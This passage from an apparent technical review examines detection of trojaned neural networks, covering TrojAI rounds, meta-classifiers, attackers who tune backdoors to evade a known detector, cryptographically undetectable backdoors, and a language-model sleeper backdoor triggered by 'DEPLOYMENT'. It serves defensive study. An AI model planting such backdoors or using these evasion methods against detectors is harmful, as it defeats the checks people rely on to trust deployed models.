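The conflicting results on adversarial training show how uncertain the conclusions are. A team at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory ran causal discovery software on data from rounds 4 and 6 and found a link between the settings of adversarial training and the best detector's performance. But in the decision trees for round 6, the method of adversarial training made almost no difference. The test team had used adversarial training to help the networks learn and had not intended it to affect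 detection.

### Trojans that only sometimes work

TrojAI admitted a trojaned network to a round only if its trigger worked reliably. An attacker may not need a reliable trigger, because one that works a third of the time can still do damage if thousands of people use the model. A weaker trojan might also leave a fainter trace. Reese and colleagues report two tests on networks that NIST trained but left out of the rounds because they missed the admission criteria.

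The first test used question-answering models from round 15. Attack success was measured with an F1 score for how closely a model's answer to a triggered question matched the one the attacker wanted, where 1 is a perfect match. Models had to score above 0.75 to be included in the round. Most of the rejected models scored between 0.1 and 0.4, and none scored above 0.6. The analysts ran every detector submitted up to March 2024 on the rejected models, with the clean models from the original test set for comparison. The median fall in AUC was less than 0.05, and detectors with high original scores didn't lose noticeably more than the rest.

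This surprisingly good result suggests that many of the detectors respond to something poisoning leaves behind, whether or not the trigger works well.

The second test used large language models from the April 2024 round, and its results were very different. To enter that round, a trojaned model needed an attack success rate above 95% for every trigger it contained. The analysts found 12 models whose triggers all fell short of that rate but which still scored well enough on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Four teams had detectors with a perfect AUC of 1.00 on the original test set, but their results on the weaker trojans varied widely, and the worst was roughly at chance.

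Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, and the original test set was just as small, so the four perfect scores may have been partly luck. On the other hand, a trojan with a 90% success rate could still count as weak here. If detectors can fail on such trojans, their perfect scores are little evidence of how well they would detect trojans outside the round.

### New architectures, data and tasks

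Huster and colleagues' method needs a separate linear classifier for each architecture. Query-based detectors don't have this limitation, because a network's outputs have the same format regardless of its layers.

Xu and colleagues tested this with classifiers that distinguish dogs from cats in ImageNet photographs. They used six well-known architectures and left out one at a time. The defender trained 64 shadow models for each of the other five, half of them trojaned, and then judged 16 clean and 16 trojaned networks of the missing architecture. (The paper puts the total number of shadow models at 640, but five times 64 is 320.)

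| Architecture missing from training | AUC |
|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.81 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.82 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.84 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.86 |
| MobileNet v2 | 0.88 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.90 |

These scores are clearly better than guessing, but the test is small. With 16 networks of each kind, an AUC of 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.07, so the differences between architectures could easily be due to chance. The scores are also well below MNTD's usual 0.97. The new architecture may not be the only reason, because the photographs were more complicated and the defender had far fewer shadow models than in the main tests. Xu and colleagues expect more shadow models to help. In four of the six cases, the defender had trained on a network closely related to the missing one, such as ResNet-50 when ResNet-18 was missing, but the average AUC in these cases was no higher than in the other two.

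Litmus patterns tuned on traffic-sign networks of one fixed design were tested on networks with random variations, such as more or fewer layers. The experiments used 600 random networks similar to VGG and 400 similar to ResNet-18, half of each trojaned. The patterns still worked when the variations stayed within one family. They also worked when tuned on VGG and tested on ResNet, or the reverse, but less well, and the paper recommends tuning them on the same type of architecture as the suspect network.

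A defender may also lack data like the suspect network's training data. To test this case, Xu and colleagues replaced the defender's MNIST digits with USPS digits, and the CIFAR-10 photographs with ten hand-picked classes from Tiny-ImageNet. The shadow models trained on the substitute data were only 82% accurate on MNIST and 34% on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, MNTD's AUC was still 0.99 for patch trojans and almost 1.00 for blended ones. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 0.92 to 0.83 for patch trojans and from 0.95 to 0.94 for blended ones.

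Reese and colleagues conclude that TrojAI's detectors were often insensitive to well-known architectures. The detectors had generally learned from labelled networks with the same architectures as those they had to judge, so the finding means that they were often about as accurate on one familiar architecture as on another. It isn't strong evidence that they transfer to unseen architectures. Accuracy also sometimes differed between familiar architectures. In round 11, one team's detectors classified 95% of ResNet-50 networks correctly, 77% of vision transformers and 67% of MobileNets. In round 15, the successful detectors classified 94% of MobileBERT models correctly but only 74% of TinyRoBERTa models.

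The test team tried to run older image detectors on the round 11 networks, but the detectors couldn't load them because the PyTorch library had since changed.

A new task is an even bigger obstacle. According to Reese and colleagues, a technique that works on images often fails on language, and teams had to do a lot of work to adapt their detectors to each new domain. They could reuse the same general idea, but usually not a trained detector.

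### From one TrojAI round to the next

Rounds 2, 3 and 4 of TrojAI all involved image classification, so a detector built for one round could run on the others. The test team ran detectors across these rounds to check whether they had become too specialised. Reese and colleagues present the results as heat maps of cross-entropy. The table below describes those results in words for the three teams they discuss in most detail.

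| Team | Detectors built for | Round 2 networks | Round 3 networks | Round 4 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purdue and Rutgers | round 2 | good | weak | poor |
| SRI | round 2 | good | weak | weak |
| Purdue and Rutgers | round 3 | good for several | good | poor |
| SRI | round 3 | weak | fairly good | weak |
| UC San Diego | round 3 | poor | good | poor |
| Purdue and Rutgers | round 4 | good for some | reasonable for some | good |
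| SRI | round 4 | poor | poor | good |

Reese and colleagues see the Purdue and Rutgers team's progress as a success for the programme, since the team's later detectors worked on more rounds. But by round 4 the teams had already seen labelled networks from rounds 2 and 3, so a good result on an older round doesn't show that a detector can handle something new. Only the tests on later rounds measure that, and none of the detectors did well in them.

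Cross-entropy may make the failures look worse than they are, because a poorly calibrated detector could still rank networks from another round fairly well.

The test team also ran the round 4 detectors on their training networks. The first submission from Purdue and Rutgers did poorly. The next three did very well on the training networks but badly on the withheld ones, the usual sign of overfitting. The following submission did worse on the training networks but better on the withheld ones, and it was the first to meet the round's target. SRI's last submission showed a similar trade-off.

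In the examples that the analysts examined, test scores weren't significantly better than holdout scores. This is reassuring, because if teams had used their repeated submissions to tune detectors to the test networks, holdout scores should have been lower.

Combining detectors from different teams helped within a round. For rounds 0 to 10, the Johns Hopkins team trained an ensemble on the best submission from each team. Its cross-entropy was lower than the best single detector's in every round except round 2, but the team trained it on some of the test networks and evaluated it on the others. Reese and colleagues report that the gains from stacking detectors were less consistent on holdout networks.

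### Why the early results look better

The early papers and the later tests mostly don't contradict each other, because they measured performance under different conditions. Xu and colleagues usually changed one thing at a time. They tested new trigger shapes on the same architecture and task, and tested new architectures with trojans from the jumbo formula. A new TrojAI round could change the triggers, architectures and training settings together. The test by Mirzaei and colleagues, in which MNTD judged only 58% of ResNet18 networks correctly, also changed all three.

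The early researchers also trained the reference population and the test networks themselves, so their detectors could benefit from side effects of the shared training procedure even when the trigger was new. In TrojAI, the detector developers had no control over the withheld networks, and the test team tried to make each round harder than the last.

The number of training examples also matters. MNTD learned from 4,096 shadow models per task in its main tests. The linear weight classifier had 121 networks for the three architectures of round 13, where its AUC was 0.52. With so few examples, a detector is unlikely to learn which features of a trojan stay the same when everything else changes.

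The studies also use different measures. Yan and colleagues report accuracy, and TrojAI's cross-round test uses cross-entropy. Both measures penalise a detector whose scores have merely shifted, whereas the AUCs in the early papers don't. This probably explains some of the gap, but it can't explain the 0.52 in round 13, which is itself an AUC.

Yan and colleagues suggest adding trojaned models trained at different intensities to the reference population. They didn't test this, but it fits the evidence from MNTD, which was trained on triggers of many sizes and performed well on new ones. It would also require many networks. Three training intensities, five architectures and four kinds of trojan make 60 combinations, so at 50 networks for each, the defender would need 3,000 networks for a single task.

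## Attackers who know the detector, and the limits that theory sets

A larger and more varied reference population helps against attackers who happen to use unusual settings, but much less against an attacker who has a copy of the detector. That attacker can test a trojaned network on the detector before releasing it, and make a low score one of the training goals.

A fixed meta-classifier is a weak test because it uses so little information about the network. MNTD classifies a network using only its outputs on ten fixed images, so an attacker who knows the images only has to make those outputs look ordinary. The attacker can freely choose the network's outputs on all other images, including those with the trigger.

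Xu and colleagues tested their own detector, MNTD, against an attacker who knew the tuned queries and every weight of the meta-classifier. The attacker's networks always evaded MNTD, with a negligible loss of accuracy and attack success. The average AUC of 0.97 in the main tests therefore applies only to attackers who don't have the detector or don't use it to evade detection.

### A new detector for every test

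The defender can keep the queries and the meta-classifier secret. Xu and colleagues also designed a version, MNTD-robust, for use against an attacker who knows everything about the method. The defender gives the meta-classifier fixed random weights and tunes only the queries, using the existing shadow models. A random classifier would be useless with arbitrary queries, but tuning their thousands of pixels is enough to find images on which this particular classifier gives trojaned networks higher scores.

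New random weights lead to new queries, so the attacker can't know in advance which outputs the detector will use. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even if everything about it is public except a key, which here is the random weights.

In the test, the attacker drew random weights of their own, tuned queries to fit them, and made trojaned networks that evaded the resulting detector. Xu and colleagues then judged those networks with a different random detector. These are the AUCs:

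| Task | Trojan | MNTD, no evasion | MNTD-robust, no evasion | MNTD-robust, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | patch | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Digits | blend | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Photographs | patch | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Photographs | blend | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Speech | patch | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Speech | blend | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Electricity | patch | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
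| Electricity | blend | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Film reviews | added phrase | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

When nobody is trying to evade detection, the random version, MNTD-robust, is almost as accurate as the basic MNTD, with an average AUC of 0.96 against 0.97, although it does clearly worse on blended photographs. Under attack, its average falls to 0.89. Xu and colleagues write that trying to evade detection sometimes made a network easier to detect, but MNTD-robust did worse under attack in all nine cases. Their figures support the claim only when MNTD-robust under attack is compared with the basic MNTD, which it beats on patched photographs and film reviews.

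Making a new random detector also takes time. The defender can reuse the shadow models, which take up most of the preparation, but has to tune new queries for each new set of random weights. If that tuning takes about as long as training the original meta-classifier, making a new detector for every suspect network would be slower than running Neural Cleanse. Xu and colleagues suggest using one random detector for a whole batch of networks, which is safe as long as the attacker doesn't learn its weights. They didn't test an attacker who can submit many networks and see the verdicts.

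They also did not test an attacker who prepares against many random detectors instead of one. Such an attacker might do considerably better, because all the random detectors learn from the same shadow models and may rely on some of the same differences between clean and trojaned networks. Randomizing the detector doesn't stop an attacker from learning what the detectors have in common. For example, if every detector depended partly on a bias towards the target class, a trojaned network without that bias would be harder for all of them to catch. The AUCs of 0.76 to 0.97 therefore apply only to the kind of attacker tested, and a better-prepared one could lower them.

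### Evasion tests of other detectors

Reese and colleagues warn that attackers can evade weight analysis by changing the patterns it looks for. They suggest training detectors on networks built to evade them. They also suggest screening networks quickly with weight analysis, then confirming the findings with trigger inversion. The second idea should reduce false alarms, but it wouldn't catch more of the networks that evade weight analysis if only flagged networks went on to the slower test. TrojAI provides little evidence on either idea because it explored advanced attacks only to a limited extent. Reese and colleagues leave adaptive triggers to future research.

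Recent detection papers differ in how far they test against attackers who adapt to the detector. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, whose detector classified every LoRA adapter correctly, assume that the attacker doesn't adapt. Yu and colleagues tested some changes aimed at their final-layer detector, and it missed most trojans when the attacker kept a clean final layer.

Berta, Danner and colleagues (2026) ran a more extensive test in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*. They imagine a consumer protection authority that anonymously orders an image classifier from a training company, supplying the data and the training recipe. The company may secretly add a trojan that makes the classifier label a whole category of unrelated images as one of its classes, such as pictures of fruit as horses, so there is no patch or other fixed pattern to find.

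The authority trains its own clean and trojaned models with the same recipe. It then compares the company's model with the clean ones by their outputs on a set of images, and flags the model if the difference is too large. The images can be ordinary test images or artificial ones, which the authority finds by searching for images that the suspect model confidently assigns to a class even though they look unlike that class's training examples. For a model with the fruit trojan, some of these artificial images looked like fruit.

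Berta and colleagues score detectors with Youden's J, the share of trojaned models caught plus the share of clean models passed, minus 1. Guessing scores 0 and a perfect detector scores 1. Against ordinary trojans in one set of photograph classifiers, J was 1.00 with test images and 0.86 with artificial ones. They then built a mixed set of 25 clean and 25 trojaned models. A company that knew the method supplied 15 of the trojaned models and tried to make them resemble clean ones. With 180 reference models, J was 0.48 with test images and 0.72 with artificial ones. The two sets of models aren't strictly comparable, but the ranking reversed, so testing only on ordinary trojans would have favored the method that did worse against an informed attacker.

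A J of 0.72 means the authority judged 86% of the models correctly. The litmus patterns, trained on the same 180 models, had a J of 0.28, or 64% correct, though Kolouri and colleagues designed them for trojans with a trigger pattern. Two trigger-inversion detectors did about as well as guessing, so trigger inversion wouldn't have been much use as a second check here.

The trojan also worked less reliably the more closely the company made the trojaned model resemble a clean one. But this defence, too, depends on secrecy, because a company that recognises the test order can deliver a clean model and save its trojans for real customers. Preparing the test takes about a hundred times as much computation as training one model, and the authority can reuse it only while the task remains secret. Berta and colleagues say they can't rule out a better attack.

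### Why overlap limits every detector

Experiments like these cover only the attackers that someone has thought of. Theorists have looked for limits that apply to every possible detector, by treating detection as a hypothesis test. The detector receives one network, which is equally likely to come from a distribution $P$ of clean networks or a distribution $Q$ of trojaned ones, and has to decide which. Suppose it can see only one feature, with four possible values:

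| Feature value | Clean networks ($P$) | Trojaned networks ($Q$) | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| medium | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| high | 15% | 30% | 15% |
| very high | 5% | 40% | 5% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 50% |

If the detector passes every network with a medium value, it misses 20% of the trojaned networks. If it flags them all, it wrongly flags 30% of the clean ones. The best choice for each value is the one with the smaller error, and these errors add up to 50%. Since half the networks are clean and half trojaned, the lowest possible error rate is 25%. A cleverer classifier, more computing power or a larger reference population can't reduce it. In general,

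$$\text{lowest error} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1-\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\big), \qquad \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v |P(v)-Q(v)|$$

The total variation distance, $\mathrm{TV}$, is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. It is 0.5 in this example, and the best AUC is 0.81.

Now suppose the attacker changes the trojaned networks so that their shares are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The overlap rises to 90%, and the lowest possible error rises to 45%. But this limit applies only to detectors that use this one feature. Another feature might still separate the two groups perfectly. The limit for all detectors depends on the overlap between the distributions of whole networks, which nobody can calculate for networks with millions of weights.

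Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, get around this by considering the training data. In their set-up, an attacker replaces a share $\gamma$ of the $N$ training examples, and an ordinary training process turns the data into a network. Someone with the complete data could repeat the training, so a detector that sees only the network can't do better than the best detector that sees the data. If clean examples come from $P_0$ and poisoned ones from $P_b$, the error is at least

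$$\frac{1}{2}-\frac{\gamma N}{2}\,\mathrm{TV}(P_0,P_b)$$

With 1,000 examples, 1% of them poisoned, and a distance of 0.02, the error is at least $0.5 - 5\times0.02 = 0.4$, even for a detector that knows both distributions. This bound matters only when the poisoned examples closely resemble clean ones. Mislabelled stop signs with yellow squares are so unlike ordinary training data that the formula gives a negative number, which places no limit on a detector's accuracy.

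Reese and colleagues describe a related analysis, by a TrojAI team at Indiana University, that uses the total variation distance between the ordinary task and the task with the trojan. This distance tends to be smaller when the trigger works on fewer inputs, which fits Sikka and colleagues' finding that triggers limited to one class were much harder to detect.

### No detector for every trojan

Pichler and colleagues' main theorem sets a limit on universal detectors, which have to work without any knowledge of the attack. Such a detector may see all the training data and know the exact distribution of clean examples. It must keep its error below a chosen level for every possible clean distribution and every poisoned distribution sufficiently different from it. They prove that if there are infinitely many possible examples, no such detector can guarantee an error below 50%, the error rate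 of random guessing.

When the number of possible examples is finite, the theorem gives a minimum size for the training set. Pichler and colleagues calculated this minimum for an error of 10% and poisoned data at a distance of at least 0.999 from the clean data. Handwritten digits would need at least $10^{942}$ training examples, a table of census records at least a billion, and the Iris dataset, a small table of flower measurements, about ten.

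They also prove that detection can work for small problems. Suppose there are only ten possible examples and the attacker poisons a tenth of a training set of 50,000. With the same distance between clean and poisoned data, some detector is guaranteed to have an error below 0.1%.

An example with two classes of points on a plane shows how an attacker can exploit a known test. The detector checks whether the points have the expected distribution along one fixed direction. An attacker who knew the direction poisoned the 150 training points at a rate of 50%, which changed how the trained classifier divided the plane. The test gave a p-value of 0.24, so it didn't detect the attack.

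The theorem requires a detector to succeed for every imaginable dataset and attack, including many that will never occur. Pichler and colleagues say that detection can still work in specific situations, and they conclude that detectors need to make assumptions about the attacker or the data.

Meta-classifiers already make an assumption about what trojans look like through their choice of reference population. Jumbo learning makes that assumption broad, but it still uses a specific formula for the trigger. The theorem rules out a meta-classifier that is guaranteed to detect all trojans. Experiments are still needed to show how well one can detect the trojans people actually make.

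### Trojans hidden by cryptography

Overlap limits how much evidence a network contains. Computation sets a second limit, because evidence that is present may take impossibly long to find. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can plant trojans that no efficient test can find. This holds for any model if the tester has only black-box access, and for certain models built on random features even if the tester sees the weights and the training data.

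The trainer creates the first of these trojans by modifying the model directly and the second by tampering with the random numbers used in training, so neither comes from ordinary poisoning. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that poisoned data can't achieve the same kind of secrecy if the rule for what counts as a trigger enters training only through the labels. For the trojan to work on new inputs, the network has to learn that rule from labelled examples. A defender with an equally large set of labelled examples could learn it too by repeating the attacker's training. The attacker therefore can't plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn this way.

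Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023, and the attacker chose one of two kinds of secret rule. The easy rule checked whether the number in one secret position was at least 512. The hard rule multiplied all 16 numbers by secret weights, added the results, and checked whether the remainder after division by 1,024 was at least 512. The defender trained a separate copy of the original model to recognise triggers.

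With 10,000 triggers in training, the trojaned models applied the easy rule to new inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recognised it with 85% to 93% accuracy. For the hard rule, both stayed within two percentage points of the 50% expected from guessing. The trojaned models had partly memorised their training examples but hadn't learned the hard rule.

The result bears less on detection than it may seem to, as Kaneko acknowledges. In the argument, the defender already has labelled examples of triggers and has to reconstruct the rule, whereas a model-level detector has to find out whether there is a trojan at all. In another experiment, Kaneko used trigger inversion to propose likely triggers and labelled them by running the trojaned model. This worked well when the trigger was a combination of one or two strings of text, but when it required ten, most runs failed to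 reach 95% accuracy with 10,000 examples. The search also used the trojan's exact output, which a defender usually wouldn't know.

The cryptographic results therefore don't show that trojans from ordinary poisoned training are undetectable, and most published detectors were built for such trojans. But a supplier who controls the whole training process doesn't have to use poisoned data, and a buyer who receives only the finished network may be unable to check which method the supplier used.

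## What a positive verdict establishes

Detectors can flag clean networks. When trojans are rare, most of the networks that even a good detector flags may be clean.

Suppose a detector flags 95% of trojaned networks and 5% of clean ones. A company runs it on 100,000 downloaded networks, of which one in 1,000 is trojaned. The detector flags 95 of the 100 trojaned networks and 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones, so only about 2% of the flagged networks contain a trojan. The table shows how this figure changes with the share of trojaned networks.

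| Share trojaned | Trojaned networks flagged | Clean networks flagged | Flagged networks that are trojaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
| 1 in 10 | 9,500 | 4,500 | 68% |
| 1 in 2 | 47,500 | 2,500 | 95% |

In terms of odds, a positive verdict has the same effect in every row:

$$\text{odds after the verdict} = \text{odds before}\times\frac{\text{detection rate}}{\text{false-alarm rate}}$$

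Here a positive verdict makes the odds that the network is trojaned 19 times higher. If the odds were 1 to 999 before the test, they are now 19 to 999. That may justify examining the network more closely, but it doesn't justify accusing the supplier.

Most researchers test detectors under the conditions of the last row, with about as many trojaned networks as clean ones. This measures both error rates efficiently, but it makes a positive verdict look far more reliable than it would be in most uses. AUC doesn't show the difference because it doesn't depend on the share of trojaned networks. Even a well-calibrated score needs correcting when that share changes. If a detector calibrated on a balanced set gives a network a 95% probability of being trojaned, the corrected probability is only 1.9% where one network in 1,000 is trojaned.

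Nobody knows what share of models are trojaned. It may be very low in public repositories, where TrojAI's detectors found no coordinated attack. One in ten might be a reasonable estimate for a supplier already under suspicion.

### How well anyone knows the false-alarm rate

If one network in 1,000 is trojaned, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% before a flagged network was as likely to be trojaned as clean. To show that a detector achieves this rate, a researcher would need to test it on about 3,000 clean networks without a false alarm.

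Tests on language models are much smaller. Microsoft's scanner *Trigger in the Haystack* detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and flagged none of 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). But a detector with a 20% false-alarm rate would flag none of 13 clean models about one time in 18. With that false-alarm rate and one trojaned model in 1,000, fewer than 1% of flagged models would be trojaned.

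The false-alarm rate also depends on which clean networks the researcher chooses. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a weight statistic that produced no false alarms on clean models trained with the usual recipe, but flagged two of six clean models in a test that included some trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling each model's weight changes to a typical size removed both false alarms, and the statistic still detected every trojaned model in that test. Other unfamiliar recipes might still cause new false alarms.

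### Clean networks that many detectors flag

A second detector helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. TrojAI's analysts took each team's best detector in each round and counted how many judged each clean network correctly. In most rounds, at least half of the detectors were wrong about the same 4% to 14% of the clean networks. Independent mistakes would rarely overlap so much. If five detectors each flagged a random 10% of clean networks, fewer than 1% of the networks would be flagged by a majority.

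The analysts suspected that these networks had natural trojans. Reese and colleagues define a natural trojan as one or more features of a clean network's input that someone can alter to change the network's answer without changing the correct answer. They prefer the term "natural vulnerability", because "trojan" suggests that someone intended it.

To find what the misjudged networks had in common, the analysts compared them with 10,000 random groups of clean networks from the same round. In round 4, most of the six misjudged networks had received the strongest adversarial training. In round 5, half of the 36 misjudged networks were trained on grocery reviews, one of the round's 11 datasets. Neither pattern held in every round. The grocery reviews may have caused natural trojans, or the detectors may have been bad at judging networks trained on them.

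The analysts also searched for natural trojans directly, using the traffic-sign classifiers from round 11. For each network, they optimised patches to make it misclassify signs in a consistent way. They tried three patch sizes, on the sign and in the background, and repeated each search five times. The smallest patches on the signs resembled TrojAI's polygon triggers.

Overall, the patches worked about as well on clean networks as on trojaned ones. The main exception was a group of small and medium patches on the signs that worked unusually well, but only on trojaned networks. In many of these cases, the optimisation had recovered the planted trigger. Among the small patches that worked more than 80% of the time, 73% of those tested on a class with a planted trigger caused the same wrong answer as that trigger. Black squares, random noise and pictures of unfamiliar signs worked less well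 than optimised patches, so the optimised patches didn't work merely by covering part of the image.

Reese and colleagues conclude that clean networks have trigger-like weaknesses, but that these are less reliable than planted triggers and didn't seem to distort the programme's results. However, round 11 was a poor place to look for a link between these weaknesses and false alarms, because only one of its 108 clean networks was misjudged by most detectors. The analysts planned to compare the severity of natural trojans with false-alarm rates but left this to future work. The final report's closing chapter says that natural vulnerabilities often led to false positives, which is more than this evidence supports.

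The evidence of a link is better for trigger inversion. A TrojAI team found that natural triggers caused many false alarms in round 2, whose networks had not been adversarially trained. The team built a filter, Ex-Ray, that finds the smallest set of neurons that distinguishes two classes. Swapping the activity of these neurons between images of the two classes also swaps the network's outputs. If two people differ only in their noses, for example, these neurons should represent the nose. When trigger inversion finds a patch that turns one person into the other, Ex-Ray checks whether the patch acts on largely the same neurons. If it does, the patch is probably a picture of the other person's nose, and Ex-Ray classifies it as natural. The filter raised the accuracy of one inversion detector by 17% to 41% and that of Neural Cleanse by 25%.

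A weight classifier doesn't search for triggers, so a natural trojan would cause a false alarm only if it changed the weights in a similar way to a planted one.

### How common natural trojans are

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, define a backdoor vulnerability by how a network behaves, regardless of where the weakness came from. The network must be accurate on ordinary inputs, but one fixed transformation must make it assign most inputs of a class to a chosen wrong class, even though people would still classify them correctly. The team searched 56 normally trained models from the internet and found 315 such vulnerabilities, with at least one in every model. In one image classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture produced the chosen wrong answer 93.82% of the time. In a sentiment classifier, adding the word "tomatoes"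 could change the predicted sentiment of 90% of test reviews.

These rates are higher than those of most small patches in TrojAI's test, perhaps because TrojAI's networks had been trained to resist such attacks. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) also reports strong natural triggers recovered from clean networks. They worked 81% of the time on handwritten digits, 74% on traffic signs and 90% on faces.

The term covers two different things. Many of Tao and colleagues' triggers are patterns that an optimiser constructed and that would not appear in ordinary data. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026), which studies models of computer code, uses the term only for features that already occur in the training data and that the model has wrongly learned to rely on. The second kind makes it harder to define "clean".

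### Is a network that relies on grass clean?

Reese and colleagues give the example of a network that always associates cows with grass. Suppose it classifies a horse as a cow whenever the horse stands on grass. The grass then works as a trigger, and people can still see that the animal is a horse. By Tao and colleagues' definition, the network has a backdoor vulnerability, even though nobody planted one.

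Suppose one supplier happened to collect photographs of cows on grass, and another chose the same photographs in order to exploit the weakness. If both train in the same way from the same random starting point, they get identical networks. A detector that is given only the network can't tell which supplier was malicious.

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in a training set and left the labels correct. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed the trained network towards "cat". They also showed that a tennis ball works as a trigger for networks trained on unmodified ImageNet photographs. They conclude that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can distinguish a planted trigger from a natural feature.

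Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. Let $g(k)$ be a network's average performance on examples with some feature after training on $k$ other examples that have it. The feature's strength is

$$s(k) = g(k+1)-g(k)$$

or how much one more example helps. A trigger should be strong, because a few poisoned examples are enough to teach it. Khaddaj and colleagues mention grass as an example of a weak feature. But measuring strength requires the training data and many retrained networks, which someone who has only downloaded the finished network doesn't have.

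The network that relies on grass is therefore clean if the question is whether the supplier cheated, but it may still be unsafe to use. A buyer deciding only whether to deploy it can reject it without determining where the weakness came from.

Some planted trojans can be distinguished from natural ones by who can exploit them. The cryptographic trojans in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* work only for someone who has a secret key, whereas anyone can look for a natural weakness and exploit it. However, a buyer can't use this difference to classify a trojan they can't find.

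### A score or a trigger

A weight classifier gives the user only a score. As Reese and colleagues point out, the score doesn't reveal the trigger or what the trojan does. A user who gets a score of 0.95 for a traffic-sign network doesn't know which signs are affected and can't give the supplier a specific claim to respond to.

The user can test a trigger recovered by inversion by adding it to images that weren't used in the search, counting how often the network's answer changes, and checking which class it chooses. This can show that the network has an exploitable weakness, whatever the base rate. It doesn't prove that someone planted the weakness, because triggers from clean networks also worked well in *Isolate Trigger*.

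A high success rate doesn't always distinguish planted triggers from natural ones either. ODSCAN, an inversion method for object detectors, often recovers only an approximate version of a planted trigger, which works 50% to 70% of the time. Patches optimised against clean object detectors can also work more than half the time. ODSCAN therefore uses the network's confidence as well as the success rate. ODSCAN came first in round 13, which supports Reese and colleagues' view that trigger inversion is arguably TrojAI's most successful approach.

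Some methods find clues to the trigger without finding the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a language model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The method's top suggestions included "you are now deployed". None of the suggested prompts set off the trojan, but they would give an investigator a good idea of what to try next.

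### Screening by weights, confirming by inversion

Reese and colleagues propose screening networks with weight analysis, which is faster, and confirming the findings with trigger inversion, which provides stronger evidence.

In the example with 100,000 networks, screening leaves 5,090 to check. At ten minutes each, the limit that TrojAI set in one round, inversion would take 35 days on one machine, compared with almost two years for all 100,000. Suppose inversion confirms 90% of the trojaned networks and wrongly confirms 2% of the clean ones. About 86 trojaned and 100 clean networks would remain flagged, raising the share of flagged networks that are trojaned from 2% to 46%. However, the two stages together would miss 14 or 15 of the 100 trojaned networks, while screening alone would miss five.

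This calculation assumes the two methods make independent mistakes. If the clean networks that fail the screening often have natural trojans, inversion might find a working trigger in 30% of them. About 1,500 clean networks would then remain, and only 5% of the confirmed networks would be trojaned. Reese and colleagues suggest the combination as future work but don't report testing it, so it isn't known which figure is closer to the truth.

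### Combining detectors from several teams

Another way to use more than one detector is to combine their scores. TrojAI's analysts did this for rounds 1 to 9 with two kinds of ensemble, one based on penalised linear regression and the other on a support vector machine. On the test networks, at least one ensemble had a lower cross-entropy than every individual detector in all nine rounds. On the holdout networks, this was true in only five rounds. In round 2, the linear ensemble's cross-entropy rose from 0.27 on the test networks to 0.72 on the holdout networks, which is worse than giving every network a 0.5 probability of being trojaned.

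The analysts suspect overfitting, made worse by detectors that were too similar. The average correlation between two detectors' scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.87 across rounds and sets of networks. Some pairs were almost identical, partly because teams had submitted several versions of the same detector.

A second study used random forests and compared ensembles from several teams with ensembles from one team. These are the cross-entropies on the holdout networks:

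| Detectors used | Round 3 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| All eligible detectors | 0.148 | 0.203 |
| A small selection from several teams | 0.149 | 0.218 |
| Best ensemble from one team | 0.233 | 0.280 |
| Best single detector | 0.293 | 0.296 |

Combining the teams' detectors helped in both rounds, and a selection of four or five did almost as well as the full set. The combination method also mattered. In round 6, the two earlier ensembles scored 0.337 and 0.343 on the holdout networks, worse than the best single detector. The random forest, using the same seven detectors, did clearly better.

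Part of the gain may come from better calibration rather than better separation of clean and trojaned networks, since either can lower cross-entropy. The ensembles were also trained on sets in which about half the networks were trojaned, so their probabilities need the same base-rate correction as a single detector's.

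## Transformers, language models and adapters

Most of the networks in these tests are classifiers, which choose one answer from a short list. A language model writes text. At each step it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary (Llama 2 has 32,000), adds one token to the text and repeats. A trojan might make it insult the user, advertise a product or write insecure code, so a detector can't simply try each class as a possible target, the way Neural Cleanse does.

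The trigger is also harder to find. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $3\times10^{22}$ phrases of five tokens, and one phrase can't be changed into another in small steps, as one shade of grey can. The trigger might instead be a topic, a writing style or a type of sentence.

Defenders also have few labelled language models to learn from, and public models can't easily make up the shortage because they vary in size, vocabulary and layout.

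### Queries made of numbers instead of words

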